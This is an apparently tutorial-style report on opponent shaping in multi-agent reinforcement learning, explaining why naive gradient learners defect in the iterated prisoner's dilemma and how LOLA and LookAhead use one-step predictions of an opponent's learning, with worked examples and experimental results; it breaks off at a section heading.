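# Anticipating an opponent's learning step: LOLA, proximal updates and the limits of one-step opponent models

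## Why do self-interested learning agents end up defecting?

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent using such a method takes into account that the others are also learning, and chooses its updates or actions to influence what they learn. The best-known method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An "opponent" is any other learning agent in the game, including one that would gain from cooperating.

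When two agents each improve their own reward and ignore each other's learning, they often settle on an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have reached. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. This failure comes from how simpler methods compute the agents' updates, and the methods in this report were developed in response to it.

### Learning by gradient steps

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its parameters $\theta$ are a list of numbers, which may be the probabilities themselves or the weights of a neural network that outputs them. The agent receives a reward after each action. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward $t$ rounds ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and we can read it as the chance that the game continues for another round. We write $V(\theta)$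 for the expected return.

Learning then means changing $\theta$ a little at a time. The gradient $\nabla V$ lists how fast the expected return rises with each parameter, and a gradient step adds $\delta \nabla V$ to $\theta$, where $\delta$ is the learning rate. The distance a step moves the parameters does not determine how much it changes the agent's behaviour. A common measure of the change in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one over the actions that the old policy takes. It is zero when the two policies agree.

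With two agents, each return depends on both sets of parameters: $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ for agent 1 and $V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ for agent 2. In naive learning, each agent follows the gradient of its own return:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2), \qquad \theta_2 \leftarrow \theta_2 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Both agents update at the same time, and each computes its gradient as if the other's parameters would stay fixed. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) notes that this ignores the other agent's learning.

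### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Foerster and colleagues used these payoffs, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each agent gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the single game, meaning the only pair of policies where neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Both agents get −2 there, but would each get −1 if both cooperated.

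In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), two players play the same game repeatedly, and each can base its next move on earlier rounds. Most work on opponent shaping restricts the players to memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a policy has five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one after each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is agent 1's move for both agents' policies. Always-defect sets all five to zero. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, so its opening probability is 1 and the other four are (1, 0, 1, 0) for agent 1 and (1, 1, 0, 0) for agent 2.

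Two memory-one policies turn the game into a Markov chain, a process in which the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. This makes it possible to compute the return exactly, without playing a single round. Let $\theta_1^s$ and $\theta_2^s$ be the two probabilities of cooperating after outcome $s$. The probabilities that the next outcome is CC, CD, DC or DD are then

$$\theta_1^s\theta_2^s, \quad \theta_1^s(1-\theta_2^s), \quad (1-\theta_1^s)\theta_2^s, \quad (1-\theta_1^s)(1-\theta_2^s).$$

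These four numbers form one row of a 4 × 4 transition matrix $P$, and the same products with the opening probabilities give the distribution $p_0$ of the first round. Agent 1's payoffs in the four outcomes are $r_1 = (-1, -3, 0, -2)$ and agent 2's are $r_2 = (-1, 0, -3, -2)$. After $t$ further rounds the distribution is $p_0^\top P^t$, so the discounted sum is a geometric series:

$$V_1 = p_0^\top \left( r_1 + \gamma P r_1 + \gamma^2 P^2 r_1 + \dots \right) = p_0^\top (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r_1,$$

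and likewise for $V_2$ with $r_2$. Since the formula is a smooth function of all ten probabilities, each agent can take its exact gradient. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ puts the result back on the scale of a single round, where permanent cooperation is worth −1 and permanent defection −2.

### Why the gradient points towards defection

Suppose first that agent 2 cooperates with the same probability in every state. Agent 1 then cannot affect agent 2's later moves, so each act of cooperation just lowers agent 1's payoff by a point. Agent 1's gradient with respect to its probability of cooperating is therefore negative in every state that play can reach. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove the corresponding result for a population of learners, each with a single probability of cooperating that does not depend on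 past moves. If partners always stay together, or always switch after a round, the average learning dynamics take the population to pure defection from any starting distribution.

An opponent that does respond changes the calculation, and one can say exactly how strongly it has to respond. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study policies that react only to the other player's last move. Agent 2 cooperates with probability $p_2$ after a cooperation and $q_2$ after a defection, and the difference $\rho_2 = p_2 - q_2$ is its degree of reciprocity. If agent 1 cooperates in a fraction $x_1$ of rounds over the long run, agent 2 cooperates in a fraction $x_2 = q_2 + \rho_2 x_1$. Let cooperating cost a player $c$ and give the other one $b$. Agent 1's average payoff is then

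$$b x_2 - c x_1 = b q_2 + (b \rho_2 - c)\, x_1 .$$

Cooperating more raises an agent's payoff if $\rho_2$ is greater than $c/b$ and lowers it if $\rho_2$ is smaller. The table above uses $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, with 2 subtracted from every payoff, so the threshold is $1/2$. Discounting raises the threshold to $1/(2\gamma)$, because the opponent responds one round later. Foerster and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.96$, which gives a threshold of about 0.52.

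Randomly initialised policies seldom reciprocate that much. If $p_2$ and $q_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their difference is zero on average and exceeds one half only one time in eight. So both agents will usually start by learning to cooperate less. The gradient also contains nothing that would build up reciprocity for its own sake, because agent 1's policy enters the formula only through $x_1$, its overall rate of cooperation. Reciprocating benefits an agent because its opponent learns to cooperate, and a gradient computed against a fixed opponent leaves that benefit out.

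Experiments support this. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners with exact gradients ended close to −2 a round. The effect also appears in larger, pretrained models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-source language models by ordinary reinforcement learning on their own rewards, in the IPD and in two games about dividing items. In the IPD, they renamed the moves A and B and removed the game's name, to test more than the models' recall of a famous puzzle. Language models come to such games with cooperative habits from earlier training, but average rewards in all three games still converged to the level of greedy play.

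### What tit-for-tat changes

Tit-for-tat has the highest possible degree of reciprocity, 1. Against it, a single defection gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 in the next round, when the defector returns to cooperation and the opponent defects. Defecting permanently yields 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round. At $\gamma = 0.96$, that gives a discounted average of −1.92 per round, compared with −1 for steady cooperation. A selfish agent therefore does best to cooperate with tit-for-tat. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that mutual tit-for-tat and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria of the infinitely repeated game. Agents can therefore reach an equilibrium and still do badly, and the learning rule strongly influences which equilibrium they reach.

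Teaching agents to cooperate unconditionally would not solve the problem. An unconditional cooperator has a degree of reciprocity of 0, just like an unconditional defector, so its opponent's gradient still points towards defection and the cooperator ends up with −3 a round. Piche and colleagues saw something similar with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. When run with little reasoning effort, it was so cooperative that greedy agents trained by naive learning could exploit it. To avoid such exploitation, *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) aims for reciprocity-based cooperation, in which an agent cooperates if and only if the others do.

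Naive learners sometimes reach cooperation on their own. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) maps where different starting policies lead, and finds that for some payoffs, two learners that start close enough to tit-for-tat end in full cooperation. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, followed the payoff gradient of a population in which everyone plays the same memory-one policy. Two identical naive learners taking very small steps would follow the same path. Of 6,561 starting policies, 1,835 led to full cooperation, 1,375 led to full defection, and the rest stopped at neither. However, a cooperating player in that calculation gave up only a tenth of what the other player gained, compared with half in Foerster and colleagues' payoffs.

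Wolfe and Plotkin kept the cost at half and found another way to get cooperation from naive learning. They simulated 2,500 agents, each of which followed the gradient of its average payoff against the whole population. When all agents had the same learning rate, the population converged to always-defect. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 around the same mean, it ended at generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives roughly half of all defections. Forgiveness ($q$) collapsed early in both cases, but more reciprocity survived when the rates varied, because slow learners had barely moved by then and still answered cooperation with cooperation. Cooperating then became advantageous for the others too. Naive learning from random starts therefore tends strongly, but not always, toward defection. Two agents that learn at the same speed have no slow learners to preserve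 reciprocity in this way.

### Three other test games

Three more games recur in this literature, and each puts a different strain on a learning rule.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Agent 1 wins a point from agent 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Naive learners can fail even to approach an equilibrium of this kind. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a simpler zero-sum game, in which agent 1 controls a number $u$, agent 2 controls a number $w$, and their losses are $uw$ and $-uw$. Each simultaneous learning step of size $\delta$ multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 + \delta^2$, so the agents spiral outwards.

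In **Chicken**, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the version used in *COLA* (2022), both get 0 if both swerve, and both get −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers a different one. Hutter names this as a key difference from the prisoner's dilemma.

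In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where coins of either colour appear one at a time. Picking up any coin earns a point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that other agent loses 2 points, so two agents that pick up every coin they can score zero on average. The policies are recurrent neural networks and the return has no closed-form expression, so the agents have to estimate their gradients from play.

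### The opponent as a moving target

In all of these games, a naive learner computes its step against the opponent's current parameters, but the opponent will have changed by the time the step takes effect. Meulemans and colleagues describe the environment as non-stationary from any single agent's point of view, and add that an agent's own actions influence the change, since the others learn from what they observe. Agent 2's next parameters, $\theta_2 + \delta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, depend on $\theta_1$. In the IPD, agent 2's next step goes towards cooperation if agent 1's degree of reciprocity is above the threshold of about one half, and towards defection if it is below. Agent 1 could choose $\theta_1$ to influence that step, but its naive gradient ignores this effect.

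## How does an agent use a one-step prediction of its opponent's learning?

LOLA adds to an agent's gradient the missing effect of its parameters on the opponent's learning. The agent predicts the opponent's next naive step, works out how that step would change if its own parameters were different, and moves its parameters partly to get a more favourable step. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) announced the method as "a small step towards agents that model other minds". LOLA models the opponent very simply, as taking a single gradient step on its own return.

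### The objective and its three-part gradient

A naive learner tries to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the return it would get after the opponent's next step:

$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big).$$

The look-ahead rate $\eta$ is the learning rate that agent 1 assumes for agent 2. Setting it to zero makes agent 1 a naive learner. The assumed rate need not equal agent 2's true rate, and Hutter notes that a much larger value amounts to looking several of the opponent's steps ahead.

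In this expression $\theta_1$ appears in two places, once as agent 1's own policy and once inside agent 2's predicted step. Foerster and colleagues simplify it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a function near a point by its value and slope there:

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2) \;\approx\; V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + \eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2)^\top \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1 .$$

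The approximation is good when the predicted step is short. The added term is the dot product of two directions in agent 2's parameter space, the one in which agent 2 is predicted to move and the one that would increase agent 1's return fastest. The product is large when the two directions align and negative when they oppose each other.

Differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ and applying the product rule to the dot product gives three terms:

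$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1}_{\text{own gradient}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2}_{\text{response to the predicted step}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2)\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1}_{\text{shaping term}} .$$

Each $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V$ is a matrix of mixed second derivatives, with a row for every parameter of agent 1 and a column for every parameter of agent 2.

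The first term is agent 1's own gradient, which a naive learner would follow. The second term corrects for agent 2's learning step by adding the change in agent 1's own gradient as agent 2's parameters shift by the predicted amount. The shaping term accounts for agent 1's influence on that step. Its matrix gives the change in agent 2's gradient when agent 1 changes its policy, and multiplying by $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ weights each change by its value to agent 1.

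Foerster and colleagues dropped the second term. They wanted the method to focus on shaping the opponent's learning, and they left the effect of the omitted term to future work. Their update is therefore

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2)\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1 .$$

Letcher and colleagues put the term back, and it is also in LOLA-DiCE, a later version that estimates the gradient differently. Hutter keeps the term too, but skips the Taylor expansion and differentiates the original objective directly. Several slightly different algorithms are therefore called LOLA. Skipping the expansion seems to matter little in small games, since Chicken was the only one of those in *COLA* where it changed the result.

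To compute any of these updates, agent 1 needs agent 2's parameters and agent 2's return as a function of both policies. It also has to assume that agent 2 learns by naive gradient steps.

### A worked example: the Ultimatum game

The Ultimatum game is small enough to compute every term by hand. A proposer divides \$10 between itself and a responder, and if the responder refuses the division, both get nothing. Hutter uses a version with two offers, a fair one of \$5 each and an unfair one of \$8 for the proposer and \$2 for the responder. The responder always accepts the fair offer.

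Let the responder be agent 1, the one that anticipates. The proposer, agent 2, makes the fair offer with probability $p$, and the responder accepts an unfair one with probability $q$. The expected returns are

$$V_1 = 5p + 2(1-p)q, \qquad V_2 = 5p + 8(1-p)q .$$

A naive responder never learns to refuse unfair offers. Its gradient is $2(1-p)$, which is positive whenever such offers occur, because accepting one earns \$2 and refusing earns nothing. The proposer's gradient is $5 - 8q$, which pushes it towards fair offers as long as the responder accepts fewer than five in eight unfair ones. Two naive learners that start from $p = q = 0.5$ first move towards more fair offers and more acceptance. Once $q$ passes 5/8, the proposer shifts back towards unfair offers, and the responder ends up accepting them.

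For a LOLA responder we need five derivatives at the starting point:

| Derivative | Meaning | Formula | Value at $p = q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\partial V_1/\partial q$ | responder's gain from accepting more | $2(1-p)$ | 1 |
| $\partial V_2/\partial p$ | proposer's gain from offering fairly more often | $5-8q$ | 1 |
| $\partial V_1/\partial p$ | responder's gain from a fairer proposer | $5-2q$ | 4 |
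| $\partial^2 V_1/\partial q\,\partial p$ | change in the responder's gradient as $p$ rises | $-2$ | −2 |
| $\partial^2 V_2/\partial q\,\partial p$ | change in the proposer's gradient as $q$ rises | $-8$ | −8 |

The own gradient is 1. The response to the predicted step is $\eta \times (-2) \times 1 = -2\eta$: the proposer is about to make more fair offers, so the willingness to accept unfair ones will matter a little less. The shaping term is $\eta \times (-8) \times 4 = -32\eta$. Each unit of extra acceptance lowers the proposer's incentive to be fair by 8, and each unit of fairness is worth 4 to the responder. Together,

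$$1 - 2\eta - 32\eta = 1 - 34\eta .$$

For $\eta$ above 1/34 (about 0.029), the gradient is negative and the responder learns to refuse unfair offers. Dropping the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped changes the gradient to $1 - 32\eta$ and raises the threshold only slightly, to 1/32. The Taylor expansion introduces no error here because $V_1$ is linear in $p$.

Suppose the responder lowers $q$ from 0.5 to 0.4. If the proposer stays at $p = 0.5$, the responder's expected return falls from \$3.00 to \$2.90. Now suppose the proposer takes its naive step with $\eta = 0.1$. At $q = 0.5$, the step raises $p$ to 0.60, and the responder's return is \$3.40. At $q = 0.4$, the proposer's gradient is 1.8, so $p$ rises to 0.68 and the return is about \$3.66. Refusing more often therefore costs the responder 10 cents against a fixed proposer but earns it about 26 cents against one that learns as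 predicted.

The threshold depends on the current policies. In general, the responder's LOLA gradient is $2(1-p) - \eta(50 - 32q)$. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$, so that unfair offers are common and usually succeed, $\eta$ has to exceed about 0.066, more than twice the earlier value. The numbers also depend on expressing the two policies as probabilities. Hutter expresses them as log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, uses $\eta = 1$, and gets a similar result. The LOLA responder's gradient is negative in part of the parameter space, while the naive responder's is positive everywhere. In the simulations in *COLA*, every algorithm tested ended at the unfair split when the look-ahead rate was low.

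### LookAhead responds to the step without shaping it

Agents that predict their opponent's gradient step are older than LOLA. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, proposed that each agent compute its gradient against the opponent's forecast strategy instead of its current one. Letcher and colleagues later named this method LookAhead. In the notation used here, agent 1 follows

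$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \hat\theta_2), \qquad \hat\theta_2 = \theta_2 + \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

and treats $\hat\theta_2$ as a constant when it differentiates. In a program this takes one extra instruction, a "stop-gradient" around the predicted step, which leaves its value unchanged but blocks differentiation through it. The own gradient and the response term remain, and the shaping term disappears.

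In the Ultimatum game, the LookAhead responder's gradient at $p = q = 0.5$ is $1 - 2\eta$, or $2(1 - \hat p)$ in terms of the predicted probability $\hat p$. The gradient is never negative because $\hat p$ cannot exceed 1, which rules out $\eta > 0.5$. The responder only adjusts its own policy to the change it expects in the proposer's, so it never learns to refuse.

Letcher and colleagues argue that LookAhead describes the timing more accurately. When both agents update at once, agent 2 computes its step from agent 1's current parameters and uses the new ones only in its next step. LOLA's objective treats agent 2's coming step as a response to the new parameters. In the example, the proposer moves to $p = 0.60$ whether or not the responder lowers $q$ in the same update, and the lower $q$ affects only the proposer's next step. The responder still benefits, one update late, if the proposer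 keeps learning, but if the proposer has stopped learning, refusing only loses money.

What LookAhead is good at is convergence. Take the zero-sum game from the previous section in which naive learners spiral outwards, with returns $V_1 = -uw$ and $V_2 = uw$. With LookAhead, agent 1 expects $w$ to become $w + \eta u$, and agent 2 expects $u$ to become $u - \eta w$. Their updates are

$$u \leftarrow (1 - \delta\eta)\,u - \delta w, \qquad w \leftarrow (1 - \delta\eta)\,w + \delta u .$$

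Each step now multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1-\delta\eta)^2 + \delta^2$. With $\delta = \eta = 0.1$, this factor is 0.9901, compared with 1.01 for naive learning, so the agents spiral inwards.

Zhang and Lesser proved a general version of this for games with two players and two actions each. If both players use the method, or if one uses it and the other is a naive learner, their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, provided the prediction is sufficiently short and the learning steps are very small. For two naive learners, earlier work had shown only that their average payoffs converge to equilibrium payoffs, while the strategies themselves can keep circling. The prediction has to be short because one that is too long can reverse the sign of a player's gradient, and the players can then settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

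They also built a practical version that doesn't need the opponent's strategy or gradient. It learns the value of each action from the agent's own rewards and uses those values to compute a rough substitute for the response term. In a simulated network of 100 agents that passed tasks among themselves, tasks took an average of 24.9 time units to complete with this version, compared with 30.3 and 34.3 with two competing algorithms.

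Converging to an equilibrium doesn't ensure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues found that LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Responding to a prediction therefore does not produce cooperation by itself, and LOLA differs from LookAhead in its shaping term.

### How the shaping term builds reciprocity

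A simplified IPD shows where the cooperation comes from. Let agent 1 cooperate with probability $p_1$ after agent 2 has cooperated and $q_1$ after it has defected, and let agent 2 cooperate with the same probability $x$ in every round. Leave out discounting and the constant −2 in the payoffs. Cooperating then costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, and the average returns per round are

$$V_1 = 2x - \big[p_1 x + q_1(1-x)\big], \qquad V_2 = 2\big[p_1 x + q_1(1-x)\big] - x .$$

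Agent 1's own gradient is $-x$ for $p_1$ and $-(1-x)$ for $q_1$. Both point towards defection.

The shaping term treats $p_1$ and $q_1$ differently. Agent 2's gradient is $2(p_1 - q_1) - 1$, which rises by 2 for each unit of $p_1$ and falls by 2 for each unit of $q_1$. More cooperation by agent 2 is worth $2 - (p_1 - q_1)$ to agent 1, always a positive number. The shaping term is the product of the two, times $\eta$: $+2\eta(2 - p_1 + q_1)$ for $p_1$ and the same amount with a minus sign for $q_1$. When all three probabilities are one half, Foerster and colleagues' version of the gradient comes to

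$$-\tfrac12 + 4\eta \;\text{ for } p_1, \qquad -\tfrac12 - 4\eta \;\text{ for } q_1 .$$

When $\eta$ is above 1/8, agent 1 learns both to return cooperation and to punish defection, so its policy moves toward tit-for-tat. The shaping term builds up this reciprocity, which a naive gradient does not account for. Once $p_1 - q_1$ exceeds one half, agent 2 learns to cooperate.

Keeping cooperation going takes a larger look-ahead rate than starting it. When agent 2 cooperates nearly all the time, rewarding it lowers agent 1's payoff by about one point a round. The gradient for $p_1$ at the critical level $p_1 - q_1 = \tfrac12$ is then $-1 + 3\eta$, so agent 1 keeps rewarding cooperation only if $\eta$ is above 1/3. The full IPD has different thresholds because it has more states and different scales, but it follows the same pattern. In *COLA*, all the algorithms tested learned mutual defection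 at a look-ahead rate of 0.03.

In this model, LookAhead's gradient is $-\hat x$ for $p_1$ and $-(1-\hat x)$ for $q_1$, where $\hat x$ is agent 2's predicted probability of cooperating. Neither component is ever positive, so LookAhead never increases $p_1$ or $q_1$.

### Estimating the gradient from play

The calculations so far require returns that one can write down and differentiate. For larger games, Foerster and colleagues extended the standard policy-gradient estimator, which uses samples to estimate the gradient of the average return, so that it also estimates the mixed second derivative in the shaping term.

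The standard estimator starts from the probability of an episode $\tau$. This probability is a product: the chance of each of agent 1's actions, times the chance of each of agent 2's actions, times the chance of each event in the environment. Two facts make it easy to differentiate. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only agent 1's actions involve $\theta_1$. So, with $u^1_t$ for agent 1's action in state $s_t$ and $R_1(\tau)$ for its discounted return,

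$$\nabla_{\theta_1} \mathbb{E}[R_1] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R_1(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_1(u^1_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

The sum is called the score of agent 1's actions. The agents play many episodes, multiply each episode's return by its score, and average the results. This requires no model of the environment. To reduce noise, Foerster and colleagues credited each action only with the rewards that came after it, and subtracted a learned estimate of the return expected from the state in which the action was taken.

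For the second derivative, they used the fact that the two agents choose their actions independently. Differentiating the episode's probability once by $\theta_1$ and once by $\theta_2$ brings out one score for each agent, and since a reward at time $t$ cannot depend on later actions, each reward needs only the scores up to that time:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} \mathbb{E}[R_2] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t r^2_t \Big(\sum_{l \le t} \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_1(u^1_l \mid s_l)\Big) \Big(\sum_{l \le t} \nabla_{\theta_2} \log \pi_2(u^2_l \mid s_l)\Big)^{\!\top} \Big].$$

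Here $r^2_t$ is agent 2's reward at time $t$. The estimate is correct on average. The matrix would be very large for large networks, but the update needs only its product with $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$. A program can avoid building the matrix by taking the dot product of agent 2's score with that vector and multiplying agent 1's score by the result.

The Ultimatum game again provides a check. Let the responder decide in advance whether it would accept an unfair offer. With $p = q = 0.5$, each agent's score is +2 for one choice (fair, accept) and −2 for the other, and the four combinations are equally likely:

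| Offer | Responder's decision | Proposer's payoff | Product of scores | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair | accept | 5 | +4 | +20 |
| fair | refuse | 5 | −4 | −20 |
| unfair | accept | 8 | −4 | −32 |
| unfair | refuse | 0 | +4 | 0 |

The samples average −8, the exact value of the second derivative, but their standard deviation is nearly 20, even in a game with one decision per player. In a long episode each score is a sum over many actions, and the product of two such sums varies far more. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes per update and kept the policies fixed within each episode. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists the high variance of these derivatives and the need to know the opponent's learning rule among LOLA's main limitations.

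### When the opponent's parameters are hidden

An opponent with competing interests is unlikely to reveal its parameters. Foerster and colleagues' answer was opponent modelling: agent 1 estimates $\theta_2$ from agent 2's behaviour and uses the estimate $\hat\theta_2$ in the LOLA update. The estimate is the set of parameters under which the observed actions were most likely,

$$\hat\theta_2 = \arg\max_{\theta_2} \sum_t \log \pi_{\theta_2}(u^2_t \mid s_t).$$

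Agent 1 can estimate a memory-one policy by counting. If agent 2 cooperated in 30 of the 40 rounds that followed a certain outcome, agent 1 estimates that agent 2 cooperates after that outcome with probability 0.75. Agent 1 gets no data about outcomes that never occur, so if both agents always cooperate, neither finds out how the other would react to a defection. Old observations also become misleading because agent 2 is still learning, so Foerster and colleagues kept refitting the model to the most recent data.

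If agent 2's policy is a neural network, agent 1 cannot recover its true parameters, because many different sets of weights produce the same policy. For example, reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the network's output. Agent 1 then predicts a gradient step for a network that behaves like agent 2's but may learn differently.

Even with opponent modelling, agent 1 still has to know agent 2's rewards to differentiate $V_2$, and it still assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner.

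### Experiments on repeated games

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and repeated matching pennies, using memory-one policies in both. They trained a pair of LOLA agents and, for comparison, a pair of naive learners, 50 times each. They ran one set of experiments with exact gradients and another with gradients estimated from play. In matching pennies, they lowered the discount factor to 0.9, which made learning more stable.

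| Agents | IPD: tit-for-tat | IPD: return per round | Matching pennies: equilibrium play | Matching pennies: standard deviation of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, estimated gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, estimated gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

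In the IPD, the LOLA agents came close to the return of −1 that permanent cooperation earns, and most of them learned tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat percentages are harder to interpret. The naive learners' 20.8% does not correspond to a whole number of 50 runs or 100 agents, and learners who earn −1.98 hardly cooperate, so the figure probably reflects partial matches with tit-for-tat. The returns are clear and have held up in a later experiment. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with exact gradients and reports −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learning.

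Estimated gradients made LOLA less reliable. The return fell to −1.17, and its standard deviation across runs rose from 0.19 to 0.34.

In matching pennies the average return is zero by construction, so its spread is more informative. Naive learners ended up with nearly deterministic strategies, which an opponent can exploit, while LOLA agents settled on playing heads and tails with equal probability. This is weaker evidence for shaping than it appears, because in a zero-sum game $V_2 = -V_1$, and substituting this into the three-part gradient makes the response and shaping terms identical. Foerster and colleagues' update is then the same as LookAhead's to first order. LOLA's stability in this game may therefore come from the damping that Zhang and Lesser had already described.

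### LOLA against other learning rules

An agent that shapes its opponent should also do well against opponents that do not use LOLA. Foerster and colleagues paired LOLA with a naive learner in the IPD, using exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.5. Returns per round are shown with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 naive | Agent 2 LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
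| **Agent 1 LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

One can read this table as a game in which each player chooses a learning rule. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises a player's return from −1.99 to −1.28 if the other player is naive, and from −1.54 to −1.04 if the other uses LOLA. A self-interested player would therefore choose LOLA in either case, and two LOLA players do better than two naive learners. A naive learner also benefits from facing a LOLA agent, getting −1.54 instead of −1.99, but the LOLA agent gains more. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, did no better than LOLA, with a return of −1.17 against a LOLA agent compared with −1.04.

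These pairings favour LOLA because the naive opponent learns exactly as LOLA assumes. Foerster and colleagues also ran a harder test, a round-robin tournament between LOLA with exact gradients and four established algorithms, in which each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. Two of the four were Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action, or of each pair of actions, and choose accordingly. The third, policy hill-climbing, gradually shifts its policy towards the action with the highest estimated value. The fourth, WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), does the same but learns faster when it is losing. LOLA had the highest average return in the IPD and came near the middle in matching pennies.

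None of the four opponents takes the gradient step that LOLA predicts, so LOLA's prediction can be wrong in detail and still be useful. But the comparison was uneven, because LOLA had exact derivatives of both players' returns, while Q-learners learn only from the rewards they receive.

### The Coin Game

Foerster and colleagues used the Coin Game to test whether the method works with neural networks and estimated gradients. In this game, cooperating means leaving the other agent's coins alone, which takes a sequence of moves. Each agent had a recurrent network with 32 hidden units and received the grid as an image. They did ten training runs each for pairs of naive learners, pairs of LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters, and pairs of LOLA agents that had to model each other.

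Naive learners picked up coins of either colour indiscriminately. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when the agents had access to their opponent's parameters, and about 60% were when they used opponent modelling instead.

A pair that takes 80% of its coins in the right colour earns three times as many points per coin as one that takes 60%. Each coin earns the pair 1 point, less 2 if it is the wrong colour, so a pair that takes a fraction $f$ of its coins in the right colour averages $1 - 2(1-f) = 2f - 1$ points per coin. That is 0 at 50%, 0.2 at 60%, 0.6 at 80% and 1 at full cooperation. LOLA with known parameters therefore achieved about three-fifths of the possible gain per coin, and LOLA with opponent modelling about one-fifth. Foerster and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the estimated parameters, which add noise and bias to the gradient.

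The share of own-colour coins also does not show why the agents cooperated. Two agents that always avoided each other's coins would score as well as two that retaliated, but a greedy opponent could exploit the first pair. In the IPD, the learned probabilities show directly that LOLA agents answer defection with defection, but the Coin Game results include no comparable measure.

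## What happens when both agents treat each other as naive learners?

When two LOLA agents train together, each predicts that the other will take a naive gradient step. Both predictions are wrong because both agents take LOLA steps instead. Despite this error, pairs of LOLA agents earned close to the return of full cooperation in the IPD, but in other games the error leaves both worse off than two naive learners.

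### The Tandem game

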